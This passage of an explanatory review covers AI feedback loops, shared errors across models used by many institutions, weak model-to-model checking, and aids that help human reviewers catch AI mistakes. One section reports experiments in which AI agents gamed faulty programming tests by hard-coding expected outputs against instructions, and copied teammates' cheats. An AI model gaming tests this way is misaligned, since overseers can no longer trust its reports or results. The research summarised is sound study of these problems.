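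*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign and colleagues, 2018) proved a general version of this result. As Adam and colleagues summarise it, if a city sends officers to districts only in proportion to the crimes they discover there, it eventually sends them all to the district whose crime rate was slightly higher at the start.

The problem remains even when crime rates are equal. If both districts have the same rate but 70 of the 100 patrols start in A, 70% of the crime officers find will be there, and the records will justify 70 patrols in A every month from then on. *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) addresses a problem closer to this one. It simulates a commercial policing program with drug-crime records from Oakland, California. The program kept choosing neighbourhoods that were already over-represented in police records compared with estimates of where people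 used drugs.

Both studies use simulations or mathematics, and real police forces don't send every patrol where a program tells them to. They also learn of many crimes from residents' calls, which depend less on where officers are. Including those calls in the data should weaken the loop, but not remove it if people in some districts are less willing to call the police.

### When a model labels its own training data

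A model can also affect later data without anyone making a decision about a person. If people use software to tag their photos and then post the tagged photos online, developers who collect them to train the next version also collect the software's mistakes. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) works out when the resulting bias stays limited.

In each round of their set-up, people label *m* new examples and the current model labels *k*. Developers add both to all the earlier data and train a new model. Let δ be the largest gap between the bias in a newly trained model's outputs and the bias in the data it learned from. If δ doesn't grow as the data set gets larger, then in every round, however many there are,

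change in bias since the start ≤ ((m + k) ÷ m) × δ

If people label half of the new examples, the bias can't change by more than 2δ. If they label a fifth, the limit is 5δ, and if they label none, there is no limit. Fresh human labels therefore help limit the change in bias, as does a model that reproduces the proportions in its training data.

Many models don't preserve the proportions of labels in their training data. Taori and Hashimoto imagine photos of women in health care that could show either a doctor or a nurse, with two-thirds of them labelled "nurse". A model that always gives the most likely answer will label every photo "nurse", for the same reason that the network trained on nearly random judgements of faces answered "more sad" every time. A model that labels a random two-thirds of the photos "nurse" keeps the original proportion.

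They tested the limit by retraining image models over many rounds.

| | Dogs among animals and vehicles | Women in activities such as cooking |
|---|---|---|
| Share in the original data | 50% | 70% |
| Share in the first model's answers | close to 50% | 90% |
| Effect when models labelled half of the new images | up 0.3 points | 95% |
| Effect when models labelled 80% of them | up 0.8 points | 97% |

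The dog model had a small δ and stayed stable for 90 rounds. It also became more accurate because its data set had grown tenfold, so a developer would have had good reason to keep retraining it. For the pictures of people, δ was about 20 points. With half of the labels supplied by humans, the limit allowed a rise of 40 points, from 70% to more than 100%, so it gave no protection. The share of women came close to 100% within 16 rounds, but most of the rise was already present in the first model, before it had labelled anything.

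GPT-2, a small language model, exceeded the formula's limit in one test where it always searched for the likeliest text. The average number of quotation marks in its answers rose from 2.5 to 5.7 over 13 rounds. When it chose its words partly at random, the average rose only from 0.4 to 0.6. Taori and Hashimoto think that searching for the likeliest text violated the assumption about δ.

The same concern applies to today's chatbots, whose developers collect text from an internet that now contains much AI writing. Hardt cites studies in which models degenerated after repeated training on generated text, a decline researchers call *model collapse*. He also cites studies in which fresh or accumulated human text kept the models stable, as the formula would suggest.

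### Evidence from real institutions

Evidence from models in use is limited. Outside medicine, Adam and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis by Malik of the Zestimate, Zillow's house price estimate. Malik found that it amplified errors in house prices, particularly by raising prices when the estimate was too high. The analysis documents a feedback loop in a real market, although Malik reconstructed it after the fact.

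Early warning systems had already affected some hospital records before the recent wave of AI. In *The early warning paradox*, Logan Ellis, Palmer and colleagues (2025) used data from King's College Hospital in London to examine how these existing systems affect the evaluation of new models. Staff respond to the warnings, so a developer who doesn't account for them can get paradoxical results. If a new model flags a patient whom the old system helped to save, the flag will look like a false alarm.

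The most direct attempt to measure the loop comes from St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto, which has used a model called CHARTwatch since October 2020 to predict which patients on its medical wards will get worse. The model runs every hour and sends high-risk alerts to the doctors' phones (*From compute to care*). Colacci, Adam and colleagues surveyed clinicians about 100 consecutive alerts and checked the patients' charts to help decide whether to retrain the model (*Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*).

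The clinicians had already expected 36 of the alerts, agreed with another 30 and disagreed with 34. They were more likely to act on alerts they agreed with. Simulations in which doctors follow every prediction therefore differ greatly from practice at this hospital. An alert that staff already expected is also less likely to change what happens to the patient.

Colacci and colleagues then simulated retraining under a range of conditions. In the setting closest to CHARTwatch, about 10% of alerts saved a patient who would otherwise have had a bad outcome. Each retraining changed the AUROC by less than 2%, but the losses added up. Leaving out patients who received an alert and then stayed well seemed to help, though a hospital can do this only if it has logged its alerts.

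The Toronto estimate is much less alarming than the simulation by Vaid and colleagues, in which a single retraining cut the AUROC from 0.82 to 0.74 even though only 5% of correct alerts prevented a death. It is probably the better guide to an ordinary ward, because it starts from what clinicians did. But it comes from one hospital and 100 alerts, and Colacci and colleagues have so far presented it only as a poster. They still simulated the retraining, and they had to judge from surveys and charts whether an alert had changed a patient's outcome, because nobody can observe that directly.

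These loops can almost certainly occur, because they follow from how institutions record outcomes and train models, but how much damage they do in practice is largely unknown. None of these medical studies compares a model that a hospital retrained on affected records with one trained on similar records that no model had influenced. That comparison requires hospitals that have never used a model for the same purpose, and these become harder to find as more hospitals adopt such models.

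## What changes when many institutions use the same model, or models check each other's work?

A job applicant gains little from trying another employer that uses the same model, just as a patient gains little from moving to another hospital that uses the same sepsis score.

Suppose 1,000 qualified people apply to ten employers, and each employer wrongly rejects 10% of them.

| | Employers' errors are independent | Employers share one model |
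|---|---|---|
| Wrong rejections in total | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People with at least one wrong rejection | about 650 | 100 |
| People whom all ten wrongly reject | almost certainly none | 100 |

If ten employers each wrongly reject 10% of the same 1,000 qualified applicants, and their errors are independent, an applicant's chance of being rejected by all ten is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If the employers share a model that makes the same errors for all of them, that chance rises to one in ten, and the same 100 people are rejected by every employer. An employer that checked only its own decisions would find a 10% error rate in both cases. Someone would have to compare all ten employers' lists to notice those 100 people.

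### Measuring shared failure

*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) measures the effect of algorithmic monoculture, the reliance on the same or similar models. It divides the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently. For example, if two lenders each refuse 10% of applicants, 1% of applicants would be expected to be refused by both if the refusals were independent. If both lenders refuse the same 4% of applicants, the ratio is 4.

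A high ratio doesn't prove that anyone made a mistake. Someone who applies for jobs as a lawyer without having passed the bar exam should be rejected everywhere.

Bommasani and colleagues trained pairs of models on German credit records to test whether shared data raises the ratio. In each pair, one model predicted whether a loan was good and the other predicted its size. Some pairs were trained on the same people's records and others on separate samples. The error rates were nearly identical, but models with shared records failed the same people more often. In a similar test with US census data, the pattern was less regular, and the ratio was higher for individuals than for racial groups. An audit that compares only groups could therefore miss people whom every system fails.

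Building on the same large general-purpose model had mixed effects. Image classifiers adapted from one such model failed the same people less often than classifiers trained from scratch on a single small dataset, the opposite of what the researchers predicted.

Evidence from real hiring is consistent with the credit experiment. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) examined decisions by employers that all screened applicants with algorithms from one vendor, pymetrics. More people were rejected by every employer they applied to than would be expected if the employers had decided independently. In data from an earlier study of 108 large US employers that did not all use the same screening system, the rate was close to that expected from independent decisions. However, the two datasets differ in other ways, and employers that buy the same product may also want the same kind of person.

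### How a better algorithm can lead to worse hiring

Sharing a model can harm employers as well as the applicants it excludes. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, prove that two firms can each have good reason to switch to the same, more accurate algorithm and both end up with worse staff.

In an invented example, two firms each hire one of three candidates, two good and one unsuitable. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm's own recruiters rank the unsuitable candidate first 10% of the time, second 30% and last 60%. A vendor's algorithm is more accurate, with rates of 2%, 32% and 66%, but it gives both firms the same list. The table shows a firm's risk of hiring the unsuitable candidate.

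| | Other firm uses its own recruiters | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| This firm uses its own recruiters | 16.25% | 17.25% |
| This firm uses the algorithm | 9.1% | 17.0% |

Each firm lowers its risk by using the algorithm, whatever the other does, so both adopt it. Each then faces a 17.0% risk, compared with 16.25% if both had kept their recruiters. The firm that chooses second is worse off because it has to take the second name on the same list the first firm used, mistakes included, whereas its own recruiters would have reassessed the two remaining candidates.

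The proof covers two firms with one job each, candidates who accept any offer, and recruiters at different firms whose errors are independent. It also requires that when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, each list's first choice is better on average than its second, and that the firm choosing second does better when the first firm's ranking is less accurate. Under these conditions, however good the recruiters are, some algorithm more accurate than they are will have this effect.

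A much more accurate algorithm wouldn't leave the firms worse off. If the vendor's list put the unsuitable candidate last 90% of the time and both firms used it, each firm's risk of hiring that candidate would fall to 5%. The paradox is a danger mainly when a shared model is only slightly better than the separate judgements it replaces.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

An employer that buys its model from a different company may still get one that has learned the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 language models to multiple-choice questions. In one dataset, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, when random choice would give 33%. In another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some agreement is natural, because one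 wrong answer is often more plausible than the rest. More worryingly, accurate models shared more of their errors than less accurate ones did, even when they came from different companies.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate real CVs and simulated firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms chose at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When the firms used 20 different models, about 20% got none. If they all used the same model, 75% would get none. Using different models therefore helped a lot, but far less than independent judgement would have. Some of the CVs were probably a poor fit for the job, so it was not an error for every firm to reject them.

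Measurements from 2026 suggest that the problem persists in newer models. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 maths problems to 67 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems, 5.2% of the total. The correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.3%, so a buyer who compares models only in pairs will underestimate how often they all fail together. Seventeen is a small number, and a few of these problems may have wrong answers in the key, which would make every model appear to fail.

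*Monocultural Biases* (2026) reports that 17.3% of applicants in a test of hiring biases were excluded everywhere, compared with 5.6% for base models, which have no instruction tuning. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) found about three times as much excess agreement between two models from 2026 as between two from 2024. But most of its 2026 models were closed and most of its 2024 models were open, so the year may not be the cause. The newer models also agreed more with human readers.

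Some models' errors are much less correlated than others'. Across 62 tasks in *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the deviations of Claude and Gemini had a correlation of 0.12, while correlations within a group of weaker models averaged 0.90. An institution that wants models with different errors has to measure the correlation on its own task.

Two employers that use the same model in different ways may reject different people, at least near the cut-off. Gao and Jiang (2026), in *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated*, used GPT-5.5 to screen invented CVs, once in a single step and once through a dialogue between one copy acting for the employer and another for the candidate. They set the cut-off so that both methods passed about the same number of people. Of the borderline applicants, 43 passed the single step in all three runs and 36 passed the dialogue, but only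 24 passed both. Human recruiters add less variety than one might hope, since people choosing interview lists largely followed a biased AI's recommendations.

### When sharing a model is the better choice

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026), the latter also a co-author of the 2021 proof, argue that critics have overstated the danger. If there are 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten people will be left jobless whether the firms use one algorithm or 90, because the runner-up at one firm becomes the top candidate at the next. Sharing a model changes who is left out, and whether it harms a disadvantaged group more depends on how biased the available algorithms are.

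This is a good answer for jobs, where rejecting one applicant means another gets the offer. It doesn't work for the sepsis score in the invented hospital. When every hospital's model misses a patient, nobody else gets a diagnosis as a result, and using different models would reduce the number of patients who go untreated. Loans and welfare benefits are closer to the sepsis case when everyone who qualifies can get them.

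Hedden and Raghavan also argue that discrimination is easier to find and remove when it comes from one algorithm. In the manufacturer's test of the cost-based program for choosing patients, a single change to what the program predicted removed most of the bias, which supports their argument. But each customer still has to install a vendor's correction, and many organisations kept the first version of Epic's sepsis model for years after Epic released a better one.

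Human decision-makers also share biases. Recruiters tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with a foreign accent, which weakens the assumption that firms' own judgements are independent. But human bias varies between firms. Bommasani and colleagues cite a study in which 21% of firms accounted for 46% of the racial bias in interview decisions, so an applicant could avoid much of it by applying elsewhere.

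*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared forecasts of real events by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while Spiro gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. The gap is probably exaggerated, because two forecasters who both say 50% will have identical errors whatever happens. The models' pattern of bias across five subjects closely resembled that of human forecasters before ChatGPT, which suggests that the models learned it from people. Spiro found no sign that the models had since influenced human forecasts, but the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated.

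Using different models has disadvantages for applicants too. In the job-market simulation by Kim and colleagues, people who found work got an employer they liked better when all firms used one model, because the same few candidates received many offers and could choose among them. When firms chose at random, someone who sent 30 applications was about seven times as likely to find a job as someone who sent one. With a shared model, they were only about twice as likely. Separate systems therefore favour people with the time to send many applications. Firms also hired best with the newest models, even though these made more similar errors than a random selection of models.

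Hedden and Raghavan accept two objections to using a single algorithm. Separate algorithms can bring more information to a market, and a single algorithm may never give an unfamiliar kind of candidate the chance to prove its assessment wrong. They suggest combining many algorithms into one shared score, which outperformed both separate algorithms and a single algorithm in their simulations. But the simulated algorithms made independent errors, and Chen found that combining real language models rarely outperforms using the best one alone.

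Hedden and Raghavan cite a proof that firms free to choose their own ranking methods get at least half of the best possible total value, which limits the economic loss. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) finds no grave risk to overall welfare in its model of a hiring market. Both results concern totals, so they don't rule out harm to the particular people whom a shared model rejects.

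### Why a second model is a weak check

Shared errors also matter inside a single institution. Many institutions now use one language model to check another's work because it is quick and cheap. If both models make the same mistake, the check does not flag it.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often this happens. If two models wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

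share of false claims that both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Take 1,000 false claims, of which one model accepts 100 and the other 50.

| Correlation between errors | False claims that both accept |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5 |
| 0.3 | about 25 |
| 0.69 (the maximum for these error rates) | 50 |

An office that assumed independence would expect five false claims to get through. At a correlation of 0.3, five times as many do.

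Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models and found that using a checker from a different developer lowered the correlation, from 0.36 to 0.26 with one way of reading the models' internal activity. With that method, the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The models' own error rates mattered at least as much, so an accurate checker from the same family may be better than a less accurate one from another.

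Adding more checkers helps little. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. With an average correlation of 0.391 between their errors, the number of independent votes they were worth was

9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

The majority vote of the nine-model panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Answers were scored against the majority view of 100 people, and the sentences were chosen partly because people disagree about them, so some of these errors are defensible readings. Even when all nine models agreed, they were right only 91% of the time. Disagreement between models can be a useful warning to a reviewer, but agreement is weaker evidence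 that an answer is right than it seems.

### When a model trusts another system's all-clear

In a chain of systems, the second often receives the first one's conclusion before producing its own. For example, software companies use language models to look for security flaws with the help of analysis tools, which scan code and report whether it contains the necessary safety checks.

In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave models pieces of real code, each in a version with a known flaw and a repaired version, along with notes from such a tool. Some notes were true, while others wrongly described a missing check as present or an existing check as missing.

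One DeepSeek model found 75% of the flaws in 83 pieces of code when given true notes and 64% when given false assurances. False warnings improved its accuracy on the repaired versions, and it correctly cleared 79% of them instead of 67%. The warnings led it to look for the check, which it then found, but it had no reason to look when given an assurance. In a repeat with seven newer models, false assurances again swayed verdicts more than false warnings did, and they reduced the share of flaws found by 13 to 19 percentage points in four of the models.

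Breast-screening readers likewise missed more cancers when the AI had marked nothing. A manager reading the final report sees that two systems found no problem, although the second may only have repeated the first. Liu and Gao invented the false notes, so the experiment doesn't show how often real tools produce false assurances.

Telling the model to treat assurances as unproven claims seemed to work at first but failed in a second test. It worked better to have the model check each note against the code in a separate step, then show it which notes were wrong. On 300 new pairs of code, this raised the DeepSeek model's detection rate by 12 points when it was given false assurances. For a second model, the gain was about half as large and could have been due to chance.

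### Cheating that spreads between agents

Chains can also pass on bad methods. *Agents* are AI models that carry out tasks with little human direction, often in teams whose members read each other's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Sumer Vaid (2026) used 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to study how cheating spreads among them.

In one experiment, AI agents had to solve programming problems that came with a faulty test, which correct code could not pass. They could submit correct code anyway or report the fault, but they were told not to cheat by writing code that merely produced the answer the test expected. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of past work, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

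AI agents can copy a cheat even after a reviewer has rejected it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the record cheated. Vaid suggests that agents treat an accepted cheat as permission, and that even a rejected one shows them how to cheat. An institution may therefore need to hide rejected work from other agents, since labelling it is not enough.

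Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the previous work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. It reached only 12% when honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test.

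The networks were a somewhat extreme case, because every agent was a copy of the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5, tested separately, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. A mixed network might therefore contain agents that stop the spread. The cheating also didn't always last. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. But in a different experiment, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record.

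All the tasks involved programming, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the findings don't show how often such a chain starts in a real company. But a manager who looked only at the test results would have seen code that passed, and would have thought that the agents that reported the fault had failed.

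## What helps reviewers catch a model's errors?

Most institutions still rely on a human reviewer because a second model is a weak check on the first. Qazi and colleagues found in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* that training alone does not make reviewers reliable. Researchers have therefore tested changes to what reviewers see and when they see it.

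The sceptics in the emissions study also rejected more correct figures, so making people more suspicious is not enough. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls accepting wrong advice *over-reliance* and rejecting right advice *under-reliance*. A good intervention reduces over-reliance without adding much under-reliance.

### Warnings

The easiest measure is to tell people that the AI makes mistakes. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute added warnings to their tissue experiment, in which people classified samples first with a biased AI's labels and then without them. The table shows how often they misclassified the kind of sample that the AI got wrong.

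| Experiment | What participants read | Errors with the AI on | Errors after it was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: 175 students | 20% of its recommendations are wrong | 13% | 7% |
| | 80% of its recommendations are correct | 20% | 13% |
| | No figure | 29% | 19% |
| 2: 198 people online | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 17% | 14% |
| | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3: 243 people online | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 32% | 15% |
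| | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| | The same warning, but no AI help at any point | 4% | 6% |

Telling people that the system was "20% wrong" seems to have made them more careful than giving them no figure, but this difference was clear only in the second half of the AI phase. No other difference between groups was clear. The "20% wrong" group also seemed more careful than the group told "80% correct", which describes the same system, but chance could explain that difference.

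The general warning nearly halved errors in the second experiment. In the third, it barely changed them while participants were using the AI, and warned participants made eight times as many errors as people working alone. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning still reduced inherited bias, because once the AI was off, only the unwarned group did significantly worse than people who had never used it. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other, so the second experiment is better evidence for this conclusion.

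Someone can know that an AI makes mistakes and still not recognise one. In the first experiment, the students who read no figure estimated the AI's error rate at 22%, closer to the true 17% than the other groups' estimates, yet they followed the wrong labels most often. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a 400-person trial of a permanent disclaimer and other measures, and concludes that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour.

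### A rating for each recommendation

A general warning doesn't identify which recommendation a physician should doubt. Qazi and colleagues tried to supply that information in a second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, published in June 2026. The design resembled that of their first trial, with 72 physicians trained in AI, six written cases, and serious errors planted in three of ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations.

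The trial gave physicians two aids. The first was a general cue, ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test. The second was specific to each case and showed the average rating that three models from different families gave the recommendation, as a number and a coloured traffic light. Physicians with both aids scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the recommendations. The uncertainty range is 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the true benefit could be slight or very large. The trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the accuracy figure.

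The light can also be wrong. Suppose a physician catches 40% of wrong recommendations without a light, 70% of those marked red, and 10% of those marked green, because green is reassuring. The number caught with the light then depends on how many of the wrong recommendations it marks red.

| Of 100 wrong recommendations, marked red | Caught with a red light | Caught with a green light | Total caught |
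|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 56 | 2 | 58 |
| 50 | 35 | 5 | 40 |
| 30 | 21 | 7 | 28 |

With these invented figures, the light does harm if it misses more than half of the errors. Planted errors may be easier for other models to spot than natural ones, because different models often make the same natural mistakes. A hospital considering such a light should therefore test it on errors its own model has made. It should also count how often the light turns red for a correct recommendation, since each false alarm takes up a physician's time and may lead her to reject good advice.

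### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another approach is to make people think about the case themselves before they can accept an answer. Psychologists call such designs *cognitive forcing functions*. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them on 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. In one design, participants answered first and could revise after seeing the AI's advice. In another they waited 30 seconds for the advice, and in the third they had to click to see it. Other participants saw the advice and an explanation immediately, or had no AI. The table shows how well people picked the ingredient to remove.

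| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |
| Correct when the advice was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct on all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing designs reduced over-reliance, but people working without AI still did much better on the meals the AI got wrong. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than a 30-second wait.

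Overall accuracy hardly changed, and a short calculation suggests why. A quarter of the recommendations were wrong, so if *x* is the share of correct answers when the advice was right,

0.25 × 27% + 0.75 × x = 57%, which gives x = 67%

The same calculation for advice shown immediately gives 72%. The forcing designs therefore seem to have raised accuracy by 19 points when the advice was wrong and lowered it by about 5 when it was right. At those rates, they improve overall accuracy only if more than about 21% of the advice is wrong (5 ÷ 24). With an AI that is wrong 5% of the time, accuracy would fall by nearly 4 points. The 5-point loss is a rough estimate and could be due to chance.

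Participants also found the forcing designs more complex, rating them 2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64 for designs that showed the advice immediately. They liked and trusted the forcing designs slightly less, but the differences were not statistically significant. The more people liked or trusted a design, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong. A manager who picks software by staff satisfaction may therefore pick the version that lets more errors through. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that too much friction can overload people and reduce their performance.

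The benefit was also uneven. Among people who enjoy demanding mental work, the share who got the whole replacement right despite wrong advice rose from 2% to 11%. Among the others, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance.

Asking reviewers to answer before they see the model's output doesn't ensure that they keep their answer. The participants in *Stuck on Suggestions* made their own estimate from a pathology image before they saw the AI's, and then moved about halfway towards it on average, whether or not this made them more accurate. There is evidence that correct advice can also help less when it comes late. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which suggestions helped physicians who had not yet formed a hypothesis but did little for those who had. Recording the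 first answer still lets a hospital count how often its doctors switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

### Explanations that a reviewer can check

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People working with AI did better than people alone, but on average worse than whichever of the two was better on its own. Neither explanations, which designers have long hoped would expose a model's mistakes, nor displays of the AI's confidence significantly changed performance. The experiments involved very different tasks, so comparing across them could obscure a benefit from some kinds of explanation.

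The reviewer's own ability mattered in one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe. The AI was 73% accurate on each of two tasks. People who were 55% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews reached 69% with its help, which was still less than the AI alone. People who were 81% accurate at identifying birds reached 90% with its help, more than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI.

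*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps only if it makes checking the answer easier than solving the problem. If an AI says that a maze has a way out, a reviewer without an explanation has to solve the maze or take the answer on trust. If the AI also draws the path, the reviewer can check whether it crosses a wall. A list of the factors that most influenced a credit score doesn't allow this kind of check, because it describes how the model reached the score without showing whether the score is right.

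Fok and Weld sorted 29 earlier tests by whether the AI's explanation let people check its answer. In all five where it did, people with AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. That happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three the AI's answer and confidence had been enough without an explanation. However, Fok and Weld already knew the results when they sorted the tests, which could have influenced their judgements about what counted as checkable.

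In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) ran five maze studies with 731 people. They varied the difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the pay, and all three affected how much people over-relied on the AI. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit, so an employer could get more checking by making it easier or by rewarding it.

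A source that the reader can open is often the best available aid for checking a chatbot's answer. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* summarises an experiment in which explanations alone made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while source citations were associated with less over-reliance. Citations help only readers who open them, because chatbots can invent sources, and courts have received citations to invented cases.

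Spitzer and colleagues tested explanations on 101 American radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 cases from a short text and scans. The radiologists had either no AI help or one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, with the model's natural errors left in.

| Output | Gain in accuracy over no AI | Wrong diagnoses accepted | Right diagnoses accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 5.0 points (could be chance) | 25% to 31% | 81% to 90% |
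| List of five possible diagnoses | 2.5 points (could be chance) | 63% to 80% | 75% to 88% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 12.2 points | 30% | 91% to 94% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians spot errors. Their figures only partly support this, because radiologists accepted wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as with a bare answer. GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% compared with 75%), so some of the benefit came from better advice. The benefit held after one statistical adjustment for this difference, but did not hold when the comparison was limited to cases on which all three answer formats tested were equally right or wrong.

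The failure of the five-item list is more surprising, because doctors learn to consider several diagnoses to avoid fixing on one. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that readers stop considering other diagnoses because a list of five looks complete.

### Passing uncertain cases to a person

When a model is likely to be wrong, it can also withhold its answer, which researchers call *abstention*, or hand the case to a person, which is called *deferral*.

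1. The model produces an answer and a probability that the answer is right.
2. The institution sets a cut-off, using past cases and the costs of a check and a mistake.
3. Above the cut-off, the answer goes forward.
4. Below it, the software hides the answer and a person decides.

For the office that pays $1 per check and loses $6 per uncaught mistake, the cut-off is 1 − 1/6, or about 83%. This assumes that the probabilities are calibrated and that the person who takes over gets every case right.

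The second assumption is often false, because people tend to struggle with the same cases as the model. If a model is 60% sure of its answers and staff get such cases right only half the time, handing them to staff makes the results worse. A better rule compares the model's chance of being right with the person's, which requires records of how staff do on similar cases without the model's advice.

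Abstention also changes how people treat the advice they do get. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), 455 people made eight decisions about personal finance. The AI withheld advice from one group on two of the first six decisions, then gave both groups sound advice on the last two. The 115 people who rated their own financial skill highest followed this advice in 53.3% of decisions if the AI had abstained earlier, compared with 38.2% if it had not. For everyone else, the rate was 68.1% with earlier abstentions and 73.4% without, a difference that could be due to chance.

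Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the rise to relief from the effort of weighing up each recommendation. Irritation is another possible reason. When one group got no advice, the other was recommended an alternative that was sometimes no better than the person's own choice, which may have annoyed confident people. Because the AI never gave bad advice, the experiment can't show whether the more receptive experts would have accepted more errors.

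### Sets of answers with a known error rate

An uncertain model can offer several answers instead of staying silent. *Conformal prediction* builds sets of answers that miss the right one at no more than a rate chosen in advance. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard procedure, which a hospital could apply to a diagnostic model.

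1. Take past patients whose diagnosis is known, and whom the developers did not use for training. Suppose there are 19.
2. For each patient, calculate a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis. A high score means that the model did badly.
3. Choose an error rate, say 10%. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take number (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18 as the threshold. Suppose the 18th score is 0.75.
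4. For a new patient, include every diagnosis with a score of 0.75 or less, which means a probability of at least 25%.

| | Pneumonia | Heart failure | Lung clot | Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 80% | 15% | 5% | Pneumonia |
| Patient B | 45% | 35% | 20% | Pneumonia, heart failure |

If the new patient resembles the old ones, her score is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 20 patients. Her score is at or below the threshold in 18 of those places, so the set has at least a 90% probability of containing her true diagnosis, even if the model's own percentages are not calibrated.

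That 90% is an average over all patients. The sets could contain the right diagnosis for 92% of 900 younger patients and only 72% of 100 patients over 80, and the guarantee would still hold. The guarantee can fail if the hospital's patients change. The tradeoff for a lower error rate is larger sets, as *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) explains.

Cresswell and colleagues compared conformal sets with lists that always had three answers and with no help. They recruited 450 people for three tasks: recognising objects, naming the emotion in a comment and classifying names in a sentence. The two kinds of list contained the right answer about equally often, but people did better with conformal sets on all three tasks. On the emotion task, they scored 59.1% with conformal sets and 55.4% with lists of three. Conformal sets helped most when they contained a single answer, which indicated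 that the model was highly confident.

People tended to do worse with the sets than without them on objects the model recognised poorly, such as bandages and batteries. The model's first choice was more accurate than people with sets on two of the three tasks, including the emotion task, where it was right 67.2% of the time. People were also not consistently faster with the sets.

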